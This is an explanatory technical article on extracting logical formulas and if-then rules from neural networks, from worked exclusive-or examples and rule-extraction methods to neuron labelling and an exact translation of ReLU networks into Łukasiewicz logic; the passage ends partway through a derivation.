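# Extracting explicit formulas from neural networks, and why the formulas grow too large to use

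## What it means to extract a formula from a neural network

A neural network is a function that a computer evaluates by multiplying, adding and comparing numbers. A training procedure adjusts most of those numbers until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The finished network can work very well even though its numbers, of which the largest networks have trillions, mean nothing to a person who looks at them. Formula extraction rewrites all or part of this calculation as an explicit expression, which can be an if-then rule, a logical formula, an equation or a short program.

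Extracting formulas from neural networks is part of neuro-symbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with logic and other symbolic methods. Researchers have worked on it since the 1990s. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, sorts 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. Of these, 79 extract the symbols after training, and the rest build symbols into the training or the architecture. Extraction has the advantage of leaving the trained network unchanged. An exact formula often exists, and there are procedures for finding it, but for a network of practical size the formula tends to be far too large to use.

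### A network small enough to work by hand

A neural network is built from neurons, also called units. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs x1, …, xn by a weight, then adds the products and a number called the bias to get the weighted sum z = w1·x1 + … + wn·xn + b. It then applies a fixed non-linear function to z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) neuron, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so the neuron outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise. A layer is a group of neurons that share the same inputs and pass their outputs to the next layer. A layer between the input and the output is called a hidden layer. Without the non-linear function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

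Here is a complete network with two inputs and two hidden ReLU neurons:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
output = h1 − 2·h2
```

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, take this example from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow and colleagues. Their version has one more ReLU on the output, which changes nothing as long as both inputs lie between 0 and 1. On the four inputs made of zeros and ones the network computes:

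| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function logicians call exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single perceptron, the kind of unit they studied, cannot compute it. A perceptron separates its inputs with a straight line, and no straight line has (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. The hidden layer solves this by sending (0,1) and (1,0) to the same hidden values, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, which a line can separate from the hidden values for (0,0) and (1,1).

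In one sense the network is already a formula. Substituting the hidden neurons into the last line gives ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (Heiman, Kuusisto and Turunen, 2026) defines a neuron as this kind of expression, written out in terms of the inputs. Any network can be expanded this way without losing anything, but for a network with thousands of neurons the result is as hard to understand as the weights. Extraction has to find a different expression, in a vocabulary that suits the person or program that will use it.

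### Four readings of the same network

A formula, in the broad sense, is an explicit expression built from named variables and a fixed set of operators. Rules, equations and programs all count. The exclusive-or network has short formulas in at least four languages.

In ordinary two-valued logic, the exclusive or of x1 and x2 is **(x1 and not x2) or (not x1 and x2)**. Each occurrence of a variable or its negation in a formula is a literal, and a formula that joins "and" terms with "or" is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Most lists of if-then rules also have this form, with one term per rule. One mechanical way to get a DNF is to write an "and" term for every row of the input-output table where the output is 1. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) traces this method to Claude Shannon's work on switching circuits. With n inputs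 the table has 2ⁿ rows, so the method can produce up to 2ⁿ terms.

Łukasiewicz logic allows every truth value from 0 to 1. Its "or" is x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y), its "and" is x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1), and its "not" is ¬x = 1 − x. On the values 0 and 1, these are the ordinary Boolean connectives. In this logic, the network computes **(x1 ⊕ x2) ⊙ ¬(x1 ⊙ x2)**. When the inputs sum to at most 1, x1 ⊕ x2 equals their sum and x1 ⊙ x2 is zero, so the formula gives x1 + x2. When the sum exceeds 1, x1 ⊕ x2 stays at 1 and x1 ⊙ x2 equals x1 + x2 − 1, so the formula gives 2 − x1 − x2. Both results match the network's output. *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2024) obtains the one-variable version, (x ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬(x ⊙ x), directly from the network's weights.

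Written as an equation, the network is 1 − |1 − x1 − x2|, which equals 1 when the inputs sum to 1 and decreases as the sum moves away from 1 in either direction. Written as a program with inputs a and b, it is the single line `return a != b`, where `!=` means "is not equal to".

All four are correct on zeros and ones, but they differ on other inputs. A grid that also includes the value ½ is enough to show this. For instance, at (½, ½) the network outputs 1, while the program returns false, which counts as 0.

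| Language | Where the formula equals the network | Agreement on the nine inputs with values 0, ½, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DNF | the four binary inputs | 4; no meaning on the other five |
| Łukasiewicz formula | every input between 0 and 1 | 9 |
| Equation | every input with x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 9 |
| Program | the four binary inputs, and a few fractional ones by coincidence | 4 |

The equation applies to the widest range of inputs, but it doesn't match the network everywhere. At (−1, 0), both hidden neurons are inactive and the network outputs 0, while the equation gives −1.

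Exclusive-or can also be written as "(x1 or x2) and not (x1 and x2)", and O'Reilly's *Appendix A. Exercise Solutions*, the answer key to a machine-learning textbook, accepts both this form and the DNF. The two are equivalent in two-valued logic but differ when Łukasiewicz connectives replace the ordinary ones. The "not both" form becomes the formula above, which matches the network everywhere on the unit square. The DNF becomes (x1 ⊙ ¬x2) ⊕ (¬x1 ⊙ x2), which simplifies to |x1 − x2|. It equals 0 at (½, ½), where the network outputs 1. So a rule that is correct on every binary input does not determine what the network computes between those inputs, even after someone has chosen a logic that can express intermediate values.

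### Reading, editing and checking

Stan and colleagues hope extraction will produce something that domain experts can inspect, edit and log for an audit. Their toy example is the rule that if a patient is over 60 and smokes, then the risk is high. A doctor can disagree with that rule more easily than with a network weight of 0.37.

A formula is also easy to edit directly. If the exclusive-or network should respond only when x1 is on and x2 is off, we can correct the DNF by deleting its second term. Correcting the network itself requires new weights, for example those of a single neuron ReLU(x1 − x2), and the old weights don't show what the new ones should be. Editing the formula doesn't change the network, so we must then either run the formula instead or convert it back into a network. Zhang and Bölcskei give a construction for converting Łukasiewicz formulas.

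The last reason to want a formula is that a solver can check its properties. A satisfiability solver is a program that either finds true-or-false values that make a logical formula true or proves that there are none. If we add to the DNF the requirement that x1 and x2 are both true, each of its two terms contradicts that requirement. The solver therefore reports that no solution exists, which proves that the formula never gives 1 when both inputs are on. A truth table is enough to check this for two inputs, but Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such solvers also handle problems with millions of variables, which are too many for a table.

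A proof about a formula holds for the network only on inputs where the two give the same output. For example, the formula "return a != b" implies that equal inputs give 0, but the network gives 1 on (½, ½). Marra and colleagues caution that a guarantee is relative to a formal specification, so it protects the user only if that specification captures what the user wanted. This applies even when the formula matches the network exactly.

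An extracted formula is not automatically readable, either. Stan and colleagues state that symbolic form alone does not make something interpretable, and that much depends on the choice of representation, its size, and how well its names connect to things the reader knows. A DNF with ten thousand terms, for example, is a valid logical formula but does not explain anything.

### Which language, which part, how exact

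Every extraction method makes three choices, and most disagreements about whether extraction "works" come from people who made them differently.

The language a formula is written in determines which functions it can express briefly. Rules suit inputs that are yes-or-no facts or thresholds on a measurement. Łukasiewicz formulas suit ReLU networks because both describe functions made of flat pieces joined without jumps. Plain Łukasiewicz logic allows only whole-number slopes, though, and Zhang and Bölcskei note that training does not produce whole-number weights unless someone enforces them. Extended versions of the logic cover fractional and real weights. Equations suit physical quantities. Programs can loop, so a few lines can cover inputs of any length.

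The four readings above cover the whole network, but one can also rewrite a single component, such as h2, which is exactly x1 ⊙ x2 on the unit square and "x1 and x2" on binary inputs. On binary inputs, h1 counts how many inputs are on, and a count of 2 is not a truth value in any of these logics. Heiman and colleagues handle such values by mapping the range from −k to k linearly onto the range from 0 to 1. With k = 2, the counts 0, 1 and 2 become ½, ¾ and 1. The formula then matches a rescaled copy of the neuron, and the reader has to undo the scaling.

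A formula for one component can also use other components as its variables. On binary inputs, the output of the network is "h1 is positive and h2 is zero", which is true but doesn't help a reader who doesn't know what h1 and h2 respond to. Marra and colleagues make a similar point about systems in which a network supplies symbols to an explicit reasoning step. An explanation in those symbols is faithful to the reasoning step but doesn't explain how the network arrived at the symbols. They cite a driving system that must stop for red lights and pedestrians, and that may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights. Its rule for stopping looks right and gives the right answer, and the error appears only when someone reuses the symbols for an ambulance, which may cross a red light but must still stop for people.

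The smallest target for extraction is a reason that explains a single decision, such as why the network output 1 on (1, 0). A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the remaining inputs are. For exclusive-or, the only sufficient reason is the full input, because flipping either value flips the output. For h2 on the input (0, 1), x1 = 0 is sufficient alone. Such reasons can be short even when a formula for the whole network would be enormous, but each covers only the inputs that share the listed values.

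Finally, a formula can be exact or approximate. An exact formula equals the network on every input in a stated domain. "Exact on binary inputs" and "exact on the unit square" are very different claims, as the program shows. An approximate formula only has to come close, and its fidelity measures how often, or how closely, its output agrees with the network's on stated inputs. The formula "x1 or x2" is half as long as the DNF and has a fidelity of 75% on the four binary inputs, with its one mistake at (1, 1). If only one input in a hundred is (1, 1), the same formula has a fidelity of 99%. A fidelity figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used, which is why testing agreement is a subject of its own. Fidelity differs from accuracy because it compares the formula with the network rather than with the truth, so a faithful formula repeats the network's errors.

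Whether a formula is exact can also depend on what counts as the output. If training had produced a weight of −1.98 on h2 instead of −2, the network would output 0.02 on (1, 1), and the DNF would no longer be exact. If the user treats any output above ½ as a yes, the DNF is exact again.

### Measuring length

The size of a logical formula is its length, the number of literal occurrences in it. The DNF for exclusive-or has length 4. The Łukasiewicz formula also has length 4, counting variable occurrences as Zhang and Bölcskei do. The size of an equation is usually the number of nodes in its expression tree, which has one node for each occurrence of an operator, constant or variable. By this count, 1 − |1 − x1 − x2| has 8 nodes and the unrolled network has 13.

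Length in this sense charges for every repetition. Suppose one wants the exclusive-or of three inputs, and gets it by feeding the output of the small network, together with x3, into a second copy:

```
p = (x1 ⊕ x2) ⊙ ¬(x1 ⊙ x2)
q = (p ⊕ x3) ⊙ ¬(p ⊙ x3)
```

Counting occurrences over both lines, names included, gives 8. To write q as a single formula in x1, x2 and x3, one must paste the first line into the second twice, and the length is 10. The gap looks harmless. But each further input doubles the pasted formula and adds two, while the version with names grows by one line of four. At ten inputs the single formula has length 1,534 and the version with names has size 36. (The DNF for the same function on binary inputs has 512 terms of ten literals each, or 5,120 literals.)

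Naming hidden results does not always shorten the formulas. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026) show two networks with different layouts that compute the same function of one variable x, and both flatten to six x's joined by ⊙. Written with one formula per neuron, one network has 5 occurrences of x and hidden-result names in total, while the other has 8 because it never uses a hidden result more than once. Their method keeps the formulas separate to preserve the network's layout, which flattening discards, rather than to save space.

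So a formula of length 1,534 may be hopeless to read or quite orderly, depending on how much of it repeats. Naming the repeated parts makes the formula shorter, but the reader then has to know what each name means. In the chain above, p means "exactly one of the first two inputs is on", which is easy to remember. A hidden neuron in a trained network has no such description, so if a formula is short only because it refers to forty of them, the reader still has to work out what each one means.

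## Extracting if-then rules from a trained network

The earliest extraction methods date from when networks were small enough for a program to examine every neuron separately. They treat each neuron as a switch and look for the smallest sets of inputs that are enough to turn it on. Each set becomes the "if" part of a rule.

### One neuron at a time

Take a neuron with five yes-or-no inputs, a to e, whose weights are 4.1, 3.9, 3.6, 0.3 and 0.2. It turns on when the weighted sum exceeds 7 (in other words, its bias is −7). No weight is negative, so an extra active input never turns the neuron off, and a set of inputs is enough if its own weights add up to more than 7. The search tries small sets first:

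1. No single input is enough, because the largest weight is 4.1.
2. Three of the ten pairs are enough: a and b (8.0), a and c (7.7), b and c (7.5). The best of the other pairs reaches only 4.4.
3. A triple that contains one of these pairs adds nothing new. The remaining triples combine d and e with one of a, b or c, and the best of them reaches 4.6.
4. Every set of four contains at least two of a, b and c, so the search can stop.

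The result is **(a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c)**, which means "at least 2 of a, b, c". It gives the same output as the neuron on all 32 possible inputs and no longer includes d or e.

Negative weights need one more step. If a sixth input f had a weight of −2, the search would replace f with "not f", give it a weight of +2 and raise the threshold from 7 to 9, without changing the function the neuron computes.

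The search above tested 18 of the 31 non-empty sets. A neuron with 50 inputs has about 10¹⁵ such sets, so practical versions of the search limited the size of the sets they tried and could miss longer rules.

### Counting instead of listing

An M-of-N rule fires when at least M of its N listed conditions hold. It can be much shorter than the equivalent DNF. "At least 2 of 3" needs three literals instead of six, and "at least 5 of 10" needs ten instead of 1,260, because the DNF has a five-literal term for each of the 252 ways to choose five conditions from ten.

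In 1993 Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published a method for extracting if-then rules without trying every set of inputs. It sorts a neuron's weights into groups of similar size and replaces each weight with its group's average. It then deletes any group too weak to affect whether the neuron turns on, retrains the biases to compensate for the changes, and writes what remains as a rule based on how many inputs in each group are on.

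In the example, the groups are {4.1, 3.9, 3.6}, with an average of 3.87, and {0.3, 0.2}, with an average of 0.25. One large input contributes 3.87 and two contribute 7.73. The small group adds at most 0.5, which never changes whether the sum exceeds 7, so the method deletes it. The neuron is then on when at least two of a, b and c are active, because 3.87 times the number of active inputs must exceed 7.

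Averaging gives the exact rule here, but a small change in the threshold can make it inexact. If the threshold were 7.6, b and c together (7.5) would fall short unless d or e were also true. The exact rule would be (a and b) or (a and c) or (b and c and d) or (b and c and e), which has ten literals. The averaged weights would still give "at least 2 of a, b, c", which is wrong on one input out of 32. Retraining the bias couldn't fix this, because the averaged neuron weights a, b and c equally and the original doesn't. Still, most readers would probably accept 97% fidelity in exchange for a rule with three literals.

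Towell and Shavlik built their networks from hand-written rules and then trained them, so the weights started out in groups, an advantage that most people extracting rules do not have. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) note in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* that this method and others like it either assume a single hidden layer or need control over the training.

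In *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, Odense (2019) searched for M-of-N rules in every layer of several deep networks, using an adjustable penalty for complexity. In general, only the final softmax layer, which turns the network's scores into class probabilities, had rules that were both simple and accurate.

### Learning from the network's answers

Another approach ignores the weights and uses the network as an oracle that labels any input we give it. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik did this in 1996 with TREPAN, which grows a decision tree that imitates the network. A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of tests, and each path from its root to a leaf is an if-then rule.

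An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as the tree grows. If each test halves the examples, only about 31 of 1,000 remain after five tests. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path so far and using the network to label them. It always extends the leaf with the largest estimated gain in fidelity, which depends on how many inputs reach the leaf and how often the tree's output differs from the network's there. Its tests can be M-of-N rules, so the neuron above would need only one test. The user can control the tree's size directly by choosing when to stop the process.

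This approach works for a network of any architecture. Its weakness is that a tree learner chooses one test at a time. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a version of exclusive-or that has ten inputs between 0 and 1, of which only the first two matter. Neither is informative alone, so the learner is no more likely to choose them than the eight irrelevant ones. C5.0, a standard tree learner, trained on the network's outputs for the available data, produced a single rule with no conditions and a fidelity of 53%.

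### Working back through the layers

DeepRED, which Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen published in 2016, extracts rules one layer at a time. It first learns rules that predict the network's answer from the last hidden layer. Each condition in those rules then becomes a yes-or-no target, and DeepRED learns rules that predict it from the layer before. It repeats this until it reaches the inputs.

The small exclusive-or network, with h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), shows how the pieces fit together. On binary inputs, the rule for the output is "if h1 > 0.5 and h2 ≤ 0.5, then 1". The condition h1 > 0.5 holds if x1 is on or if x2 is on. The condition h2 ≤ 0.5 holds if x1 is off or if x2 is off. Each condition can therefore hold in two ways, and substitution produces every combination:

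| Reason for h1 > 0.5 | Reason for h2 ≤ 0.5 | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| x1 on | x1 off | impossible |
| x1 on | x2 off | x1 and not x2 |
| x2 on | x1 off | x2 and not x1 |
| x2 on | x2 off | impossible |

The two rules form the disjunctive normal form (DNF) of exclusive-or. In a larger network, the combinations multiply at every layer, so the number of rules can grow exponentially.

ECLAIRE (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2021) avoids the multiplication by replacing whole rules instead of single conditions. For the rule above, it would label each training input by whether "h1 > 0.5 and h2 ≤ 0.5" holds, then learn rules that predict the label directly from x1 and x2. If one hidden rule turns into 10 input rules and another into 15, the total is 25. ECLAIRE does this separately for each hidden layer, pools all the rules and combines their predictions by vote. Its running time grows polynomially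 with the size of the network and the data, while DeepRED's grows exponentially.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the methods on several tasks. For DeepRED, they used their own variant with the newer C5.0 tree learner. The table shows the fidelity and the average number of rules over five runs.

| Task | C5.0 on the network's answers | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or with ten inputs | 53%, 1 rule | 88%, 9,150 rules | 91%, 87 rules |
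| Breast cancer, receptor status | 93%, 22 rules | 92%, 4,141 rules | 95%, 48 rules |
| Gamma rays in telescope data (MAGIC) | 85%, 58 rules | 81%, 5,143 rules | 87%, 396 rules |
| Particle detection (MiniBooNE) | 94%, 151 rules | 86%, 263 rules | 95%, 1,485 rules |
| Recognising 26 letters | 60%, 468 rules | 4%, 16,203 rules | 56%, 1,219 rules |

ECLAIRE clearly improves on DeepRED, but it still uses 87 rules for exclusive-or, where four would cover both answers. On the other tasks it gains little over the simple tree. On the particle task it uses about ten times as many rules to gain half a percentage point of fidelity, and on the letters it does worse than the tree.

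Later work weakened the exclusive-or example, which had looked like the best argument for using the hidden layers. *CGXplain* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) replaced the tree learner with column generation, an optimisation technique that searches over combinations of conditions and penalises each rule and each condition. The version that used only the network's outputs found nearly the exact thresholds for exclusive-or, and the hidden layers added no useful rules. The earlier failure came from choosing one test at a time, not from ignoring the hidden layers. Hemker and colleagues did find the hidden layers useful on harder tasks. Their rule sets had over 80% fewer conditions than ECLAIRE's, with slightly higher fidelity.

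### Stopping at one layer

ECLAIRE and CGXplain still go through every hidden layer. *NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025; listed for ICLR 2026) chooses one layer, writes the rules in terms of its neurons, and works out what those neurons mean in a separate step.

The method begins by choosing a threshold for each neuron and each class. It scores a threshold by its purity, which is the share of the class's inputs at or above the threshold plus the share of all other inputs below it. If a neuron reaches the threshold on 90% of sad tweets and stays below it on 85% of the rest, its purity is 1.75. A neuron unrelated to the class scores about 1, and a perfect one scores 2. The neurons with the highest purity become the hidden predicates for that class. Each predicate is true when its neuron reaches the threshold.

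Every training example of the class then gives a pattern of true and false predicates, and each distinct pattern becomes one "and" term, or clause. Geng and colleagues give an example with four predicates and three distinct patterns: all four true, only p4 false, and only p3 false. The DNF for these patterns has twelve literals, while the equivalent formula "p1 and p2 and (p3 or p4)" has four. The method shortens the rules by training a decision tree on the predicates. The tree can also drop conditions that don't help separate the class from the others.

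The final step, called grounding, connects each predicate to the inputs. For tables of measurements, the method collects the inputs that make the predicate true and those that make it false, then learns a small tree or expression that separates the two groups.

Geng and colleagues tested this on four of the small benchmarks and describe their rules as the most concise. Their figures for "average clause length" do not support that, because the column mixes two quantities. For the older methods it gives the total number of conditions in the rule set. ECLAIRE's 263 on exclusive-or, for example, is its 87 rules times their average length of 3. NEUROLOGIC's own figures must be lengths per clause, because they are smaller than its clause counts and every clause has at least one condition. Multiplying them by the number of clauses makes the comparison fair:

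| Task | CGXplain: fidelity, clauses, total conditions | NEUROLOGIC: fidelity, clauses, total conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or with ten inputs | 92.4%, 3.6, 10 | 90.3%, 10.8, about 73 |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 94.7%, 5.9, 22 | 92.7%, 5.8, about 21 |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 89.1%, 5.2, 28 | 92.0%, 3.6, about 10 |
| Gamma rays (MAGIC) | 91.5%, 7.4, 12 | 90.8%, 6.0, about 22 |

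NEUROLOGIC's rules are shorter and more faithful than CGXplain's on one task, about equal in length on another, and longer on the other two. Its clear advantage is speed. It took 1 to 17 seconds per task, while CGXplain took 9 to 463.

Geng and colleagues also applied the method to a DistilBERT language model already trained to sort tweets into anger, joy, optimism and sadness. The model has six layers and about 66 million parameters. Rules from the first layer classified 39% of the tweets correctly, and accuracy rose with each layer. Rules from the sixth layer reached 80.58%, compared with 80.59% for the model itself. That rule set has 114 clauses with four to six conditions each on average, or about 540 literals in total.

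Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee fidelity, though, because two classifiers that are each wrong on 19.4% of the tweets could disagree on up to 39% of them. By the sixth and last layer, the model has also done nearly all its computation, so the rules describe only how it turns the result into an answer. This fits Odense's finding that simple and accurate rules mostly exist for the final layer.

### What to call the neurons

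A clause such as "neurons 298 and 242 are on" is hard to interpret without knowing what those neurons respond to. To find out for DistilBERT, Geng and colleagues hid one word of a tweet at a time. If this switched a predicate off, they linked the predicate to the hidden word and its position, such as "sad" near the end of a sentence. In the first layer, the leading rule for sadness depended mainly on words like "the", "i" and "of", while in the sixth it depended on "sad", "lost", "depression" and "nightmare".

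Some of these names have little evidence behind them, although they look sensible. The sixth-layer neuron with the highest purity for joy is tied to "laughter" because of two tweets and to "hilarious" because of one. The word cues are also a weak substitute for the neurons. When used to detect sad tweets, they reached an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for a standard dictionary of emotion words. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of sad tweets found with the share of flagged tweets that are sad.) F1 is not directly comparable with the 80.58% accuracy of the neuron rules, but a score near 0.5 suggests that the words miss much of what the neurons respond to.

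In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) used logical formulas to name neurons in image networks. They used a collection of pictures in which people had marked the regions showing each of 1,105 concepts, such as water, beds or the colour blue. For each neuron, they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then searched for the combination of concepts, joined by "and", "or" and "not", whose regions best matched the neuron's. They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area that both sets of regions cover divided by the area that at least one covers. The search starts with single concepts, keeps the ten best formulas at each step and extends each by one concept.

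Longer labels fitted better, with the average IoU rising from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts and improving little after that. An earlier system that allowed only one concept labelled one neuron "bullring". With ten concepts, the neuron's label covered pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, and its IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.17. A person would call it a detector of sports grounds, but the concept list had no such entry. Another neuron was labelled "cradle or autobus or fire escape" because the list had no term for vertical rails.

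Even the longer labels leave most of the behaviour unexplained, since an IoU of 0.099 means that the label and the neuron share only a tenth of their combined area. Part of the gap may come from the search. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that keeping only the best few formulas can miss the best label, and that checking every formula in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. The method also needs images with marked regions, and *CoSy* (2024) notes that this limits it mainly to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image.

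A label that matches a neuron well isn't always useful either. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that compares two sentences, and the label for one of its neurons reached an IoU of 0.586. The label amounts to "the first sentence contains a noun, and the second does not contain 'sleeping', 'alone' or 'nobody'". It fits well mostly because nearly every sentence has a noun, and Mu and Andreas list the neuron's role as unclear.

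NeSyFOLD, which Padalkar, Wang and Gupta introduced in 2023, extracts image classification rules from a network and names the concepts in them. It turns each filter in the last convolutional layer into a yes-or-no value, depending on how strongly the filter responds to the whole image. A rule learner then writes a logic program over these values, with default rules and exceptions, such as "the image shows a bedroom if filter 12 is on, unless filter 40 is on". NeSyFOLD then compares each filter's strongest responses with labeled regions of the images and replaces the filter's number with the best-matching concepts, so that "filter 12" might become "bed". The classification depends only on the filters, so a wrong name doesn't change the program's accuracy, and a reader can't detect the mistake from the rule alone.

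### Whether a neuron has one meaning

All these names work only if a neuron has a meaning short enough to write down. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 image neurons and judged 31% of them polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. Many researchers concluded from results like this that single neurons are the wrong unit to study, and turned to features that a second network learns from many neurons together.

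In October 2026 Cammarata disputed that view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons are understandable after all. Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation. An early audit of the language model Qwen3-32B estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as a single thing.

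In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Another model used these descriptions to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. The test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. A neuron that fires only on Colorado could pass with the description "US states", because random passages seldom mention any state. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

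Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a language model's neurons fire and what the neurons add to its output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron they describe promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its triggers seem unrelated, but its effect is the same in both cases. "Promotes John" would therefore be a good name in a rule about the neuron's effect on the output, but a poor one in the "if" part of a rule, where the reader needs to know when the neuron is on.

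A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests whether neuron descriptions are useful in practice by choosing neurons partly from their descriptions and using those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

These results don't transfer directly to the rules from DistilBERT. The 2026 studies concern the hidden units inside a language model's layers, while Geng and colleagues' published code takes its predicates from a whole layer's output values. The thresholds also differ. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence, and are easiest to describe, in roughly the top and bottom 3% of their activations. A predicate that has to be true for most sad tweets needs a much lower threshold, so a name that fits the strongest activations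 may not fit the predicate.

The number of neurons is another obstacle. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needs about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. The study did not test whether each of these neurons has a single meaning, but even if each did, a rule with 286,000 variables would be unreadable.

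## Reading an exact logical formula off the weights

Rules learned from a network's answers usually only approximate the network, even when researchers call them "exact". In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) fit a decision tree to a trained network's answers and then copy the tree's branches into rules. They call this an "exact translation" of the network into logic, but explain later in the paper that only the copying is exact. On a breast cancer dataset, the 14 resulting rules were right 89% of the time and the network 94%, so the two disagreed on at least 5% of the cases.

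A formula can equal a network if the logic's connectives do the same arithmetic as the neurons, as they do in Łukasiewicz logic. Its "and" is a ReLU neuron, x ⊙ y = ReLU(x + y − 1). Its "or" takes one neuron and a subtraction, x ⊕ y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), and its "not" is 1 − x. Combining these operations turns any Łukasiewicz formula into a ReLU network that computes the same values. Converting a network into a formula is harder, and some networks have no equivalent formula.

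### McNaughton's theorem

In 1951 Robert McNaughton proved which functions Łukasiewicz formulas can express. A function f that takes n inputs between 0 and 1 and returns a value between 0 and 1 has a formula exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. f is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps.
2. There is a finite list of linear polynomials m1·x1 + … + mn·xn + b, all with integer coefficients, such that f equals one of them at every point.

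Every formula meets both conditions, because a single variable does and the connectives only add, subtract from whole numbers and cut off at 0 or 1. The converse, that every function that meets them has a formula, is harder to prove. *Łukasiewicz Logic with Actions for Neural Networks training* (2025) notes that a constructive proof, one that shows how to build the formula, came after McNaughton's.

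The theorem implies that some very simple functions have no formula. These include the constant ½, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 when x passes ½, and x/2, whose slope is not an integer. In Boolean logic, by contrast, Zhang and Bölcskei point out that every function from zeros and ones to zeros and ones has a formula.

A ReLU network with integer weights and biases computes a continuous function made of linear pieces with integer coefficients. If its output stays between 0 and 1 whenever its inputs do, a logical formula for it must exist. Zhang and Bölcskei report that older methods for constructing the formula, which start from the list of linear pieces, work only for functions of one variable. Their algorithm starts from the weights and handles any number of inputs.

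### From neurons to connectives

The algorithm relies on the clipped neuron, σ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), whose output is always a legitimate truth value. It has three steps.

**Step 1: replace each ReLU neuron by clipped neurons.** A ReLU neuron can output values above 1, but never above some bound B, because its inputs are bounded. For a neuron whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, we can find a bound by adding up its positive weights and its bias. The algorithm cuts the neuron's range into slices of height 1 and gives each slice its own clipped neuron:

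```
ReLU(t) = σ(t) + σ(t − 1) + σ(t − 2) + …    (continue until the shifts reach B)
```

For t = 1.7, the first slice contributes 1, the second contributes 0.7, and the rest contribute nothing. The next layer gives every slice the same weight it gave the original neuron. If B is 0, the neuron never turns on, so the algorithm deletes it.

**Step 2: turn each clipped neuron into a formula.** Let f = m1·x1 + … + mn·xn + b be the neuron's weighted sum, with integer coefficients. Number the variables so that m1 is positive and no other coefficient is larger in absolute value. Let f° be the same sum with one x1 removed, so that f° = f − x1. Then

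```
σ(f) = (σ(f°) ⊕ x1) ⊙ σ(f° + 1)
```

We can check this by looking at the value of f°:

- If f° is 0 or more, then σ(f° + 1) is 1 and has no effect. What remains is min(1, σ(f°) + x1), which equals σ(f° + x1).
- If f° is between −1 and 0, then σ(f°) is 0. What remains is x1 ⊙ (f° + 1) = max(0, x1 + f°), which is σ(f° + x1) again.
- If f° is −1 or less, both sides are 0, because x1 is at most 1.

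The check uses only the fact that x1 lies between 0 and 1. The condition on m1 ensures that the process ends, because removing one x1 brings a positive coefficient closer to zero, and after enough repetitions no variables remain inside σ. If the largest coefficient is negative, the identity σ(f) = 1 − σ(1 − f) reverses all the signs and adds a "not" in front.

Zhang and Bölcskei demonstrate this step on the neuron σ(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1). Removing x1 gives

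```
σ(x1 − x2 + x3 − 1) = (σ(−x2 + x3 − 1) ⊕ x1) ⊙ σ(−x2 + x3)
```

The sum −x2 + x3 − 1 is never positive, so its σ is 0 and the first bracket is just x1. Removing x3 from the other part gives

```
σ(−x2 + x3) = (σ(−x2) ⊕ x3) ⊙ σ(−x2 + 1) = x3 ⊙ ¬x2
```

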